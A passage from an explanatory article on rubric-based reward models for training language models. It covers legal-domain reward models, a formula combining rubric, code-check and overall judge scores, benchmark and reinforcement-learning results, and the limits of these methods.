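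Cai and colleagues took their training labels from the rubric but used separate tests, so high accuracy wouldn't just show that the reward models had copied the rubric. The style test is weaker evidence of legal judgement because it rewards text that resembles court prose, so a badly reasoned judgment in the right style could win. The test of elements is better evidence because it covers statutes, criminal charges, sentence lengths and calculations, which have right answers. The improvement from 60.3 to 66.3 on that test suggests that the reward model learned something useful that the rubric scores didn't express directly.

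None of these results shows which response a lawyer would rather use. Legal experts helped choose the criteria, but formulas and an LLM judge labelled the pairs. When two responses tie on the rubric, the reward model has to separate them by features that went with higher rubric scores in training. Those features could include a clearer explanation of the facts or just greater length. Asking lawyers to compare tied responses would show whether the model favours clearer responses or just longer ones. Bao and colleagues avoided this problem by training reward models on scientists' own ratings.

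The legal reward models were still useful for training. Reinforcement learning with the model for elements raised a language model's average on that test from 60.6 to 66.7, while a reward based only on the final answer raised it only to 60.9.

### Combining criteria, an overall score and code

Some developers combine a rubric with other kinds of scoring. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, had GPT-5 write a weighted rubric for each prompt before any responses existed. Another language model wrote short programs to check exact requirements such as word counts. A judge then marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met, and separately gives the whole response a score from 0 to 10. After rescaling everything to run from 0 to 1, the reward is

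R = (rubric score + code score + α × overall score) / (2 + α)

The number α sets the weight of the overall score. If a summary of a lease gets 0.8 on the rubric, passes one of two code checks and gets 6 out of 10 overall, the reward with α = 1 is (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.6) / 3, or 0.63. If a prompt has nothing that code can check, the reward is the weighted average of the other two scores.

Weng and colleagues tested the parts on RewardBench 2 with the same 35-billion-parameter judge throughout.

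| Parts of the reward | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric only | 77.0 | 69.4 | 54.4 | 91.8 |
| Overall score only | 80.0 | 76.8 | 61.8 | 88.6 |
| Rubric and overall score | 84.7 | 79.7 | 68.3 | 97.3 |
| All three | 85.1 | 79.5 | 71.0 | 97.3 |

The rubric alone did worse than asking the judge for a mark out of 10, and it fell furthest behind on factuality and precise instructions. A rubric written from the prompt alone can't anticipate every false statement a response might contain, but a judge reading the whole response may notice one. Combining the two scores worked much better than using either alone. Part of that gain may have little to do with the rubric, because averaging any two imperfect scores reduces random errors and breaks ties. The code checks helped mainly with precise instructions, as expected.

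In reinforcement learning, the rubric was more useful than the overall score. Weng and colleagues trained a small language model with different rewards and tested it on writing and following instructions. Its writing score rose from 50.4 to 53.2 with the overall score alone, 57.9 with the rubric alone, and 59.3 with all three parts combined. Training with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B raised it nearly as much, to 58.7. The combined reward had a much clearer advantage in following instructions, raising the score from 57.1 to 69.2, while the Skywork model lowered it to 56.1.

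These tests use general prompts, and only three ordinary users checked the trained models' responses, so they don't show whether experts would prefer professional work produced with the combined reward. The formula is also still a sum, so good marks elsewhere can make up for a dangerous error unless the judge lowers the overall score sharply. ProRubric's failure clauses are stricter, but they cancel the points for only one group. A response that would delay urgent care can still earn full marks in the other groups.
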